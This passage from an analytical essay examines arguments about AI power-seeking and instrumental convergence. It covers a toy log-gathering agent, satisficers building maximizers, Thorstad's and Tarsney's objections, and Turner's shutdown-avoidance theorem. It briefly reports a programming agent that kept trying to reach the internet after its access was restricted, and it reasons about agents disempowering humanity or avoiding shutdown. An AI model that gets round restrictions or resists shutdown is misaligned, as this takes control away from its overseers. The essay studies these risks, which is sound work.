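If the agent cares only about its chance of success, it takes all ten logs, because each pair raises that chance a little. But if it values leaving a log in the village as much as a 0.1 percentage point higher chance of success, it stops after four. Taking the next two would raise its chance by less than 0.13 points, and it values leaving them as much as 0.2 points. With a limited goal, the agent needs much less concern for the villagers to leave them their last six logs, though a limited goal doesn't make it harmless by itself.

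Yudkowsky also objects to relying on agents that settle for "good enough" results, because such an agent might build a second agent that maximizes, which would also achieve a good enough result. Benson-Tilsen and Soares raise the same problem, although they still consider limited agents a promising direction for research. A target for results doesn't by itself restrict the methods an agent uses to reach it, but this doesn't establish that the agent would build a maximizer rather than use an easier method.

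### From useful resources to catastrophe

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that even if power may help with many goals, this isn't enough to show that AI systems will seize it. Agents have several goals at once and don't always sacrifice the rest for one. Thorstad could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because he also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. An agent that does seek some power also need not seek enough to disempower humanity permanently. On a small scale, the agent that took four logs and left six sought some of a resource without taking all of it.

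Thorstad accepts that some misalignment is likely, but even a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. A catastrophe requires more extreme misalignment. The agent must either give far too little weight to people losing control of their future or value some other goal so highly that achievable amounts of it outweigh that loss.

How extreme the failure has to be depends on how much the agent gives up by sparing people. If it gives up only one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's energy, an agent that still doesn't spare them must care almost nothing about people, or care about them in the wrong way. If sparing them means losing a war with another AI system, a much milder failure could be enough. Thorstad's objection is therefore most convincing when resources are plentiful and the agent has no rivals.

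Thorstad cites language models' grasp of morality as evidence that extreme misalignment is unlikely. He told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model doesn't interpret such a goal in the crude way described in older cautionary examples. It is weaker evidence about what a system would do in a long task with real rewards. For instance, when Sun and colleagues restricted a programming agent's internet access, it kept trying to find the answers online.

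Thorstad's formal objections concern a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. It shows roughly that, for most ways of rearranging an agent's rewards among the possible outcomes, the agent does better by keeping its options open. Shutdown closes off every option, so these agents tend to avoid it. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. Dreamland offers the most options, so by the same reasoning most agents should go there. Either they would, and the danger is easy to fix, or they wouldn't, because its states are much alike, and counting options doesn't predict behavior.

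He adds that we can learn little about which goals training produces by counting the possible ones. Someone who would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her could in principle have preferred to rob her, but their actual preference isn't a matter of luck.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem avoids these two objections because it doesn't count goals. It assumes an agent that cares little or nothing about a region and shows what that implies, so it can't show that such agents are likely.

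Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but suggests that the claim may not help much with prediction, because an agent's options can't always be ranked by power. In the workshop, the ranking is easy because logs are the only resource and more logs make more bricks possible. If the agent had to choose between a forest and a wheat field, we couldn't tell which would give it more power without knowing whether it wanted to make bricks or bread.
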